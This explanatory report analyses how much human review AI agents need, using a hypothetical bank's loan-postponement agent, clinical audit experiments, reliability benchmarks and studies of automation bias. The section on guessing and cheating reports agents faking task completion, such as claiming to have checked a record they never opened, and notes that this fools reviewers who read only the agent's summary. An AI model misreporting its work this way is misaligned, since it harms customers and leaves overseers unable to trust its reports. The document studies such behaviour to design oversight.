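The researchers tested the method on clinical audits, in which the agent reads a hospital patient's record and answers a question about past care, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer, the agent has to find the scan and the blood tests, apply the medical definition and choose one of four options: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage. Each of the 16 agent systems worked through the same 750 cases. The systems'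 accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 75.7% on the half of the cases that the researchers used to set the policies.

The oversight policy was a single threshold. If the agent's confidence was below it, the case went to a person, and otherwise the answer stood. With r for the review share, a for the agent's accuracy on the cases it kept and h for the reviewer's accuracy, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

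R = (1 − r) × a + r × h

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time (h = 0.9) instead of having people review the cases. They also assumed that every review cost the same, so the policy that sent the smallest share of cases to review cost the least.

A threshold can work well on one set of cases partly by luck, so the researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. They chose the threshold on one half, aiming five percentage points above the target, then applied it unchanged to the held-out half. A policy qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range reached the target. Across 31 targets and all 16 systems, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

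The results for the AI model GLM-5.2 show why they were so strict. At a target of 76%, its policy sent 10.9% of cases to a person and reached an estimated 76.2%. But with only 375 cases, the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%, so the policy did not qualify. To pass, GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points and a review share of 32%. Testing ten times as many cases would also have helped, by cutting the statistical uncertainty to about a third. A firm that spends more on testing before launch may therefore be able to spend less on review afterwards.

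### Why two similar agents needed different amounts of review

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, with 72.8% and 72.5% of cases right. But to qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

Both figures are far higher than the accuracy gap alone would suggest. GPT-5.4 is only 3.2 points short of the target, and a perfect reviewer who picked cases at random could make up the difference by checking about 12% of them. The table adds READY's assumptions one at a time. The first three rows are simple calculations from the two accuracy figures, and the last is what Chatrath and colleagues measured on the held-out cases.

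| Assumptions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, random cases, aiming for 76% | 12% | 13% |
| Reviewer right 90% of the time, random cases, aiming for 76% | 19% | 20% |
| Reviewer right 90% of the time, random cases, aiming for 81% | 48% | 49% |
| The same, but reviewing the cases with the lowest confidence | 39.2% | 29.6% |

Most of the increase comes from the safety margin. Sending the reviewer the cases the agent is least confident about then lowers the share of cases reviewed, by about 9 points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5. The share might have fallen further if the agents had graded their confidence more finely. When an agent reports only a few different percentages, the firm has few thresholds to choose from and often has to use one that exceeds the target. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 reached 82.8% and 85.6% on the held-out cases, well above the 76% target.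 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

The contrast between the two agents is real, but it depends partly on the assumed reviewer and on which cases are counted. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed a perfect reviewer, most of the gap disappeared, with GPT-5.4 needing a review rate of 27.2% and Sonnet 5 needing 25.6%. The near tie in accuracy also held only on the half of the cases that the researchers used to set the thresholds. Their breakdown by type of answer implies that Sonnet 5 got 75.2% of the held-out cases right and GPT-5.4 got 69.3%.

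A regulated firm would probably need a much higher target than 76%. At 80%, the review share rises to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 59.2% for GPT-5.4. At 85%, it exceeds 90% for every system, but this is partly due to the assumptions. With the margin, the policy has to aim for 90%, which is the reviewers' own assumed accuracy. Reviewer accuracy made a large difference. The average review share across all targets and systems was 76% with reviewers who were right 80% of the time, 53% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and 39% with perfect reviewers.

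A stricter definition of success also increases the amount of review needed. In 21.9% of runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it investigated the case, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. Counting those runs as failures raised the review share to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. The stricter definition matters for a bank that has to show an examiner how it reached a decision. However, an audit of past care doesn't change a ledger, and the study counted every wrong answer as equally bad, whereas a bank would care much more about some errors than others.

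### Knowing which answers are wrong

Two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of human review. Suppose each handles 1,000 postponement requests and gets 950 right. One reports low confidence on 100 requests, which include 45 of its 50 errors. If an employee reviews those 100 and catches every error in them, five errors remain. The other agent is equally confident about everything, so the employee would have to check 900 random requests, nine times as many, to expect the same result.

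AUROC is a common measure of this ability. It is the chance that an agent gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the READY study, Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.601. The best score was 0.711, from Qwen-3.7-Plus, one of the least accurate systems. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12.

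Accuracy still matters. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which tied with GLM-5.2 for the highest accuracy, needed the least review of the systems that qualified, at 22.4% and 21.3%. But a gain in accuracy can be worth less than it seems if the new model fixes the errors that the old one was unsure about. Suppose a new version of the better agent above makes 20 errors instead of 50, but reports low confidence on only five of them. Accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, but the bank misses 15 errors instead of five.

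Signals other than the agent's own confidence can also help decide which answers a person should review. Chatrath and colleagues tried a policy that sent every "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" answer to a person and used confidence only for the rest. It needed slightly less review on average than confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%), because those answers were wrong much more often. They had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The bank could similarly choose cases for review using facts it can look up, such as whether the customer has two loans or an entry in the old comment field. Such rules don't depend on the agent recognising its own mistakes, but someone at the bank has to keep them up to date.

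### Running the same task several times

A test can repeat the same request to find out whether an agent's success was luck. *τ-bench* (2024), in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in s of n attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the s successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. For example, with four successes in five attempts and k = 2, the estimate is 6/10, or 60%.

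The measure distinguishes between agents that score the same on a single attempt. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 50% whether it must succeed once or four times in a row. An agent that solves every task half the time also scores 50% on one attempt, but only about 6% when it must succeed four times in a row. A bank can give the first agent the tasks it always solves and leave the rest to staff, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

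The test by Shi and colleagues is the closest of these to a bank's own work. Its fictional bank has almost 700 documents about products, procedures and software tools, and a typical task requires 19 of them and nine or ten actions. The agent has to find the right document to see the bank's policy. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same test, points out that real organisations also have internal knowledge that no model was trained on. The documents resemble the bank's rule about the "7" in that respect, except that the fictional bank wrote its rules down.

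In results from March 2026, the best agent solved 25.5% of these tasks in one attempt, and the best score for solving a task four times in a row was 13.4%. If every task had been equally hard, an agent that solved 25.5% in one attempt would have succeeded four times in a row only about 0.4% of the time. The agents must therefore have solved some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever. Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, the best scores were 39.7% for one attempt and 26.8% for four in a row, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

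Scores have since doubled. The best result in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, is 51.3%, although this does not measure success over several attempts in a row. The postponement agent would probably do much better, because Shi and colleagues chose complicated tasks and a postponement follows a short policy. But their simulated customers wrote clearly, while a real borrower may be upset, leave out the loan number or ask for "a bit more time".

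Consistency appears to have improved too. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, agents answer 80 questions from spreadsheets and documents, with five attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score for answering correctly on all five attempts, 62.5%. Its single-attempt score is outside the top three, where third place is 70.5%, so the gap between its two scores is at most about eight points. Most of its failures must therefore be on questions it gets wrong repeatedly. These are easier for a firm to handle than random failures, because testing can reveal them and the firm can send that type of question to a person. Inkling 2 Small has the best single-attempt score, 71.3%, but is not in the top three for answering correctly on all five.

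These tests don't account for a firm's own mix of work. If 95% of a bank's requests are simple, an agent could fail most of the hard tasks in a test and still handle nearly all of the bank's requests correctly. The bank can only find out by running its own test cases repeatedly, and running its 500 old requests five times each would be a reasonable start.

### Whether reliability keeps up with ability

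Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their definition of reliability covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, still works despite small changes in its surroundings, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails. They ran each task five times, reworded instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agent's tools fail.

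Progress was uneven. Most models handled tool failures and changed date formats well, but many still did worse when someone phrased the same instruction differently. This is a problem for banks, because customers will phrase a request for a postponement in many different ways. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their violations usually had minor consequences. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, an especially unwelcome error for a bank.

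Newer models were also better calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough to decide which cases to review. An agent that is right in 75% of cases and gives 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the bank find the cases it got wrong. Newer models were generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones on customer service tasks. They were not generally better at this on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web searches and files, and some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

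Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, so their finding that reliability lags behind is easy to over-read. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. An agent that fails all five attempts scores a perfect 1. If a newer model succeeds in four out of five, the score falls to 0.36, although any bank would prefer the newer model. Reliability scores can therefore stay flat while the number of errors a reviewer has to find falls sharply.

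The study is also small and predates the strongest models of late 2026. Its customer service part used only 26 tasks, because nearly half of the original 50 had faulty answers or instructions. The study's most useful lesson for a firm is that accuracy and predictability need separate tests. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be, in the researchers' words, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

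### Finished projects that a client would accept

The fastest recent progress has been on whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

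This is a large improvement, but it doesn't yet reduce the share of projects that people need to review. An agent that falls short on 58.7% of projects needs someone to check all of them, just as it did at 97.5%. But people have to redo fewer projects after the check. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking the agent's version takes one hour, and the person has to start again whenever that version isn't good enough. At the 2025 success rate, using the agent takes an average of 10.75 hours of human work per project, more than not using it at all. At the new rate it takes about 6.9 hours, almost a third less than without the agent, even though people still review every project.

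A freelance project also differs from most work inside a bank. The client supplies the files and instructions, and the freelancer returns a finished product that the client can reject. The postponement agent works inside a live system, follows a policy with unwritten exceptions, and may affect a customer before anyone reviews the result. The index measures whether an agent can produce good work, not whether it would leave alone a loan that is in legal dispute.

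### Guessing and cheating

If an agent admits when it doesn't know an answer, a bank needs less human review because it can send only those cases to a person. Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

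Differences of this size could matter more to a bank than several points of accuracy. Suppose two agents each face 1,000 questions and can answer 900 correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so it answers 59 of the remaining 100 questions wrongly and passes 41 to a person. About 6% of the answers it gives are wrong. That is well above the 1.25% threshold that applies when each error costs $500, so the bank should have a person review all 1,000 cases. The second agent has a guessing rate of 4%, so it gives four wrong answers and passes 96 questions to a person. Its error rate is about 0.4%, so the bank can leave its answers unreviewed and needs a person only for the 96 cases it passed on.

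The comparison is rough, because AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall, while a bank's agent should look up the loan and the policy. A model that guesses at obscure facts may behave better when it has the right document. A more relevant test would remove the document and check whether the agent escalates. Two of the 97 tasks in the fictional bank check that agents don't invent an answer when information is missing, but two tasks are too few to compare models.

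Cheating is harder for a reviewer to deal with than guessing. An agent cheats when it makes a task look complete without doing it properly, for example by reporting that it checked the comment field when it never opened the record. Gray Swan, a security company, found that cheating rates varied widely between models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

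GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests but had the highest guessing rate of the four models above, so a bank can't rely on one ranking to decide how much supervision an agent needs. The bank also can't assume that the 0.8% cheating rate applies to its own work, since a simple postponement may offer fewer opportunities or reasons to cheat than a test scenario. If the rate did apply, it would be low enough to skip review where an error costs $500, but 64 times too high where an error costs $50,000.

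Cheating also lowers the chance that a review catches the problem. An employee who reads only the agent's summary will see a convincing account of a check that never took place. The employee in the postponement example also opens the loan record, which takes longer but doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. Ordinary software can check simple facts, for example by blocking any change to a loan with a "7" in the comment field. Such a check costs almost nothing per case, so it is worth keeping no matter how rarely the agent cheats.

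## Experiments on how well people catch an AI system's errors

When a bank has an employee approve an agent's work, the review helps only if the employee notices the errors. The calculation of when a review pays for itself used a catch rate of 80%, but people have done much worse in several experiments. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write software with an AI agent and planted defects that the standard checks did not reveal. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted mistakes.

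### Automation bias, lost skill and overload

Suppose an employee approves a postponement for a loan that is marked "7" because it is in legal dispute. If the "7" was on the screen and the employee knew what it meant but trusted the agent's summary instead, the cause is automation bias. If the employee had forgotten what a "7" means because the agent has handled these loans for two years, the cause is loss of skill. If the employee had 20 seconds for each case and never reached the comment field, the cause is overload, which the bank could fix by giving each reviewer fewer cases.

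The causes can reinforce one another. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on machines to how people divide limited attention. If they are right, a busier reviewer will probably also trust the agent more.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the errors that automation bias can cause into commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person doesn't act because the machine gave no prompt. An employee who doesn't look for a dispute because the agent's summary mentions none makes an omission error.

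### Doctors who received wrong advice

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

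Experience offered more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked a harmless feature of a brain scan as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings, but the study had only nine readers in total.

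*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later trial that used a real language model. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with altered recommendations, since the average also includes the three with unaltered ones.

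Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that every physician in this trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't show whether the course helped. He also describes an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians about as much when they believed it came from a human expert. A bank's reviewers might therefore miss many of the same mistakes in a colleague's draft. It is fairer to compare an agent and its reviewer with the bank's old procedure and its reviewer than with a perfect procedure.

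In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, then saw an AI system's answers with its sources and could change their own. The system's errors were its own rather than planted by the researchers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the advice helped overall unless the 23 new errors were much more dangerous than the 110 corrected ones.

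### People who supervise agents

Reviewing an agent's work differs from reading a single recommendation because the work is already done and usually looks finished. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant completed six programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code that visibly failed the checks for two, and code with a hidden defect for two. The researchers warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

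In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A bank therefore can't rely on its reviewers to report which cases they are unsure about. Experience with agent tools made no clear difference, but beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. This gap gives some support to laws that require competent overseers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

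Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and that supervision must happen while the agent works. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested ways of supervising an agent as it works. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

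People who had to approve or reject each action spent about eight seconds per decision and approved 40% of the unrequested actions. In another group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Users still approved 46% of those seven. A third group wrote rules in advance, but mostly chose "ask me" and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw.

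Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The most popular unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. The participants also had no real money or data at risk. A bank employee can compare the action with a written policy, which should make a wrong action easier to recognise. Still, the study shows that asking for approval at the right moment doesn't ensure that the person will refuse.

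### Whether a person improves on the AI alone

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling correct work, so a full test has to compare a person working with an AI against each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in average scores using Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

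People and AI together scored 0.46 higher than either alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one series of experiments, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

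*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think that newer systems would do better. But the loss reappeared in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger analysis of experiments with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also varied widely between experiments.

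If the postponement agent becomes more accurate than the bank's staff, an approver who reconsiders every case from scratch may therefore make the results worse. That is a reason to narrow the approver's job, for example to stopping changes that the loan record plainly contradicts. It isn't enough reason to remove the approver, because these averages don't show whether a person prevented a few very costly errors. The newer analysis offers some support for narrowing the job, since combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but the researchers did not establish that the division of labor caused the improvement.

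### When errors become rare

A better agent leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to find. Suppose an employee costs the bank $400 per eight-hour day and reviews 200 cases in that time, or one every 2.4 minutes.

| | Agent right in 80% of cases | Agent right in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 40 | 2 |
| Cases per error, on average | 5 | 100 |
| Errors that reach customers if the reviewer catches 80% | 8 | 0.4 |
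| Errors that reach customers if the reviewer catches 40% | 24 | 1.2 |
| Cost per error caught at 80% | $12.50 | $250 |
| Cost per error caught at 40% | $25 | $500 |

The better agent is safer even with a worse reviewer. If the employee missed every error, two a day would reach customers, compared with eight from the weaker agent with a good reviewer. But the employee's review is worth much less. At a catch rate of 40%, the bank pays $500 to catch each error, which is as much as a small mistake costs.

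People could well catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors when those errors are rare, because people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 57 students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images, even though the researchers had told them the proportion.

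Epping and colleagues found that the majority verdict of seven students missed even more of the rare cells than a single student did. Majority votes help when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but when most people expect a normal image and miss the abnormal one, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely. For the same reason, a bank may gain little from a second signature if both employees expect the agent to be right.

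Alertness may also fade quickly after a visible failure. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but a reviewer of the better agent would see about 100 cases between errors, so alertness could have much longer to fade.

People don't always miss rare problems, however. Sánchez reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women. AI support for breast screening raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Only 12 observations met the definition of harm from adopting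 an AI error.

The bank's reviewer has to find what the agent overlooked. Sánchez describes a small study closer to that problem, in breast screening, where software can direct a radiologist's attention to suspicious spots. Ten British radiology readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may differ in size in ordinary screening.

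### Skill after routine use of AI

A reviewer may also get worse at the task itself. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

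The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients, the season or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The study also doesn't show whether any loss would last. Sánchez describes it as an early signal that doctors' unassisted performance may decline.

Reviewers' loss of skill would matter to a bank even if they rarely caught errors, because they may have to take over when the agent fails. If the supplier withdraws a model, staff who have spent two years only approving the agent's work may struggle to process requests themselves. The bank could have each reviewer handle some requests without the agent, though this would use up some of the labor the agent saves.

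### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies and concluded from earlier findings of this kind that people mostly can't do what the policies require. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Yiling Chen had asked online workers to predict loan defaults and criminal defendants' behaviour with the help of an algorithm. The workers couldn't reliably judge the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions or of their own.

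Green then argues that the policy affects whether agencies adopt a system. If an agency believes an official will catch mistakes, it can accept an algorithm that it would otherwise have to repair or reject. When the official then misses a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. The policy can therefore leave people worse off than if there were no reviewer and the agency had to defend the algorithm by itself.

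The same could happen at the hypothetical bank. A manager who sees that the agent mishandles 5% of requests might launch it anyway because someone checks all its work. If that person catches 40% of the errors, customers still get a wrong result on 3% of requests, and the bank would have been better off delaying the launch.

Defenders of human review can reply that many experiments test it under poor conditions. Participants often get little feedback, see the machine's answer before forming their own, and have no tool that points to likely errors. Better-designed review might work, but the evidence for the proposed remedies is uneven.

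### Planted errors and smaller caseloads

A bank could plant known errors among the real cases and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. If it added ten a day to the 200 cases, the reviewer would encounter an error about every 18 cases instead of every 100. The bank would also learn its reviewers' catch rate within weeks. It would have to keep the planted cases out of the nightly batch.

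Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea in a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for rewards. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels, and the researchers varied how often they appeared in the extra images used to give people feedback. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of them in the real work. This probably also leads to more false alarms, which at a bank would delay customers whose requests were fine.

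Feedback may have helped the programmers as well. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

The evidence for smaller caseloads is indirect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More time may help people find defects, but repairing a defect also takes time. Neither this experiment nor Yan's varied the number of cases per person, so neither shows how many postponements an employee can review well in a day.

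### Deciding first and showing the evidence

If an employee decides before seeing the agent's proposal, the proposal can't influence that first judgement, but it can still influence the final one. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, yet gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they had been right and the AI wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering first may still have given some protection.

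*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. At a bank, using AI as a second opinion would remove most of the labor savings, because an employee would have to do the whole task before seeing the AI's answer. It makes more sense for a $50,000 business loan than for a $300 car payment.

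Showing evidence for an AI's advice can help or mislead physicians. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no citation that supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. Citations also helped physicians adopt correct advice, so removing them would lose that benefit. *From model failure to system harm* describes a trial of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when the AI was systematically biased. Adding image-based explanations did not significantly change how well they resisted the wrong advice.

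A bank has an advantage here because it holds the original record. Ordinary software can place the due date, the number of days late and the comment field beside the agent's proposal, without letting the agent choose what to show. The employee would then see the evidence against a postponement as well as the evidence for it.

### Automated checkers

The most encouraging trial of a remedy so far combined a warning with automated checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though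 the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped.

Models may find errors that researchers plant more easily than errors that other models make naturally, because similar models can share blind spots. One such blind spot is missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models that compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Eight versions of the checker each had to tell faulty notes from their correct versions. They succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the faulty note contained something false, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left something out. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

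Redesigned checkers did better, but the more sensitive of two methods still flagged only 37% of notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. A checker that reads the postponement agent's summary may likewise miss a legal dispute that the summary leaves out. The software block on loans with a "7" doesn't have this weakness, because it reads the loan record directly.

Checkers that decide which cases people see can also miss errors, so it helps to review some cases that no checker has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for US food benefits. With AI that detected 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for accurate payments when staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 reached it when staff also did ordinary reviews.

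### How closely the experiments resemble a bank's queue

None of these experiments observed bank staff at their usual work. The food-benefit simulation assumed, rather than observed, that reviewers correct 80% of real flagged errors, and Chatrath and colleagues likewise assumed that their clinical reviewers were right 90% of the time.

Several differences suggest a bank's reviewers would do better. A radiologist has to interpret an ambiguous image, whereas an employee can check a due date or a comment field against the record. The employee also sees the same type of request every day and may have to answer for a mistake, while laboratory participants usually see a handful of cases and face no real consequences.

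Other differences may make people look better at catching errors in experiments than they would be at work. Researchers often make a third or a half of the AI's answers wrong so that they have enough errors to study. A bank's agent would make far fewer errors, so its reviewer would be reminded less often to be careful. Participants also know that someone is watching them, and they may be more attentive than an employee reviewing the 180th case of the day.

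Trials in real workplaces could help show how well people catch an AI system's errors, but they often measure something else. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance and those who did not. This suggests the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed its errors.

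The hypothetical bank can measure its approvers' catch rate before launch. While the agent runs in shadow mode, the future approvers can review its proposals, with some planted errors among them, at the pace the bank plans to use later. If they catch only 40% of the planted errors, the bank can improve the review or the agent before either affects a customer's loan.

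## Surveys and usage records of agents in operation

Financial firms generally supervise their AI agents closely. In a 2026 UK survey, only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. Most agent builders surveyed by Pan and colleagues in 2025 let their agents take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Software developers give their agents more freedom. As they gain experience with a coding agent, they approve fewer of its actions in advance but interrupt it more often.

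### What the builders of working agents reported

In addition to the 20 interviews, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents. They took their main results from the 86 responses about agents in regular use or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so most of the percentages come from far fewer than 86 answers. The last column of the table gives a rough range for the true share, calculated as if the respondents were a random sample, which they were not.

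| Result | Share | Answers | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 | 56–79% |
| People evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 | 57–86% |
| The agent mainly serves people, not other software | 93% | 67 | 84–97% |
| Core technical performance is the hardest challenge | 38% | 29 | 23–56% |

The 74% figure for human evaluation doesn't show that people did most of the checking, because respondents could choose several methods and 52% had a language model judge the output. It also doesn't show what share of cases people reviewed, since a team that checks one case in 50 counts the same as a team that checks every case.

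Reliability ranked first among the challenges, but it was grouped with speed, capacity and limits on computing power. Only 17% of respondents put compliance and user trust first, and 3% chose transparency and governance. But most respondents were engineers, and a bank's compliance department would probably rank these problems differently.

The interviewed teams deliberately limited their agents' steps because tasks were complex, the agents' plans varied between runs, and every step took time. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence that people had set in advance. The postponement agent, with its fixed steps and an employee's approval near the end, resembles these agents.

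Better models would remove some of the teams' reasons for caution but not others. Several teams had too few test cases to know how good their agent was, so experts reviewed its work while the team built tests from scratch. A better model wouldn't end that review by itself, since the team would still have no way to measure the improvement. Other teams found that errors increased with the complexity of the task, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. A better model should help with those errors. In five cases, the agent was hard to fit into old systems with existing security and compliance requirements, which limited what it could do or where the team could use it.

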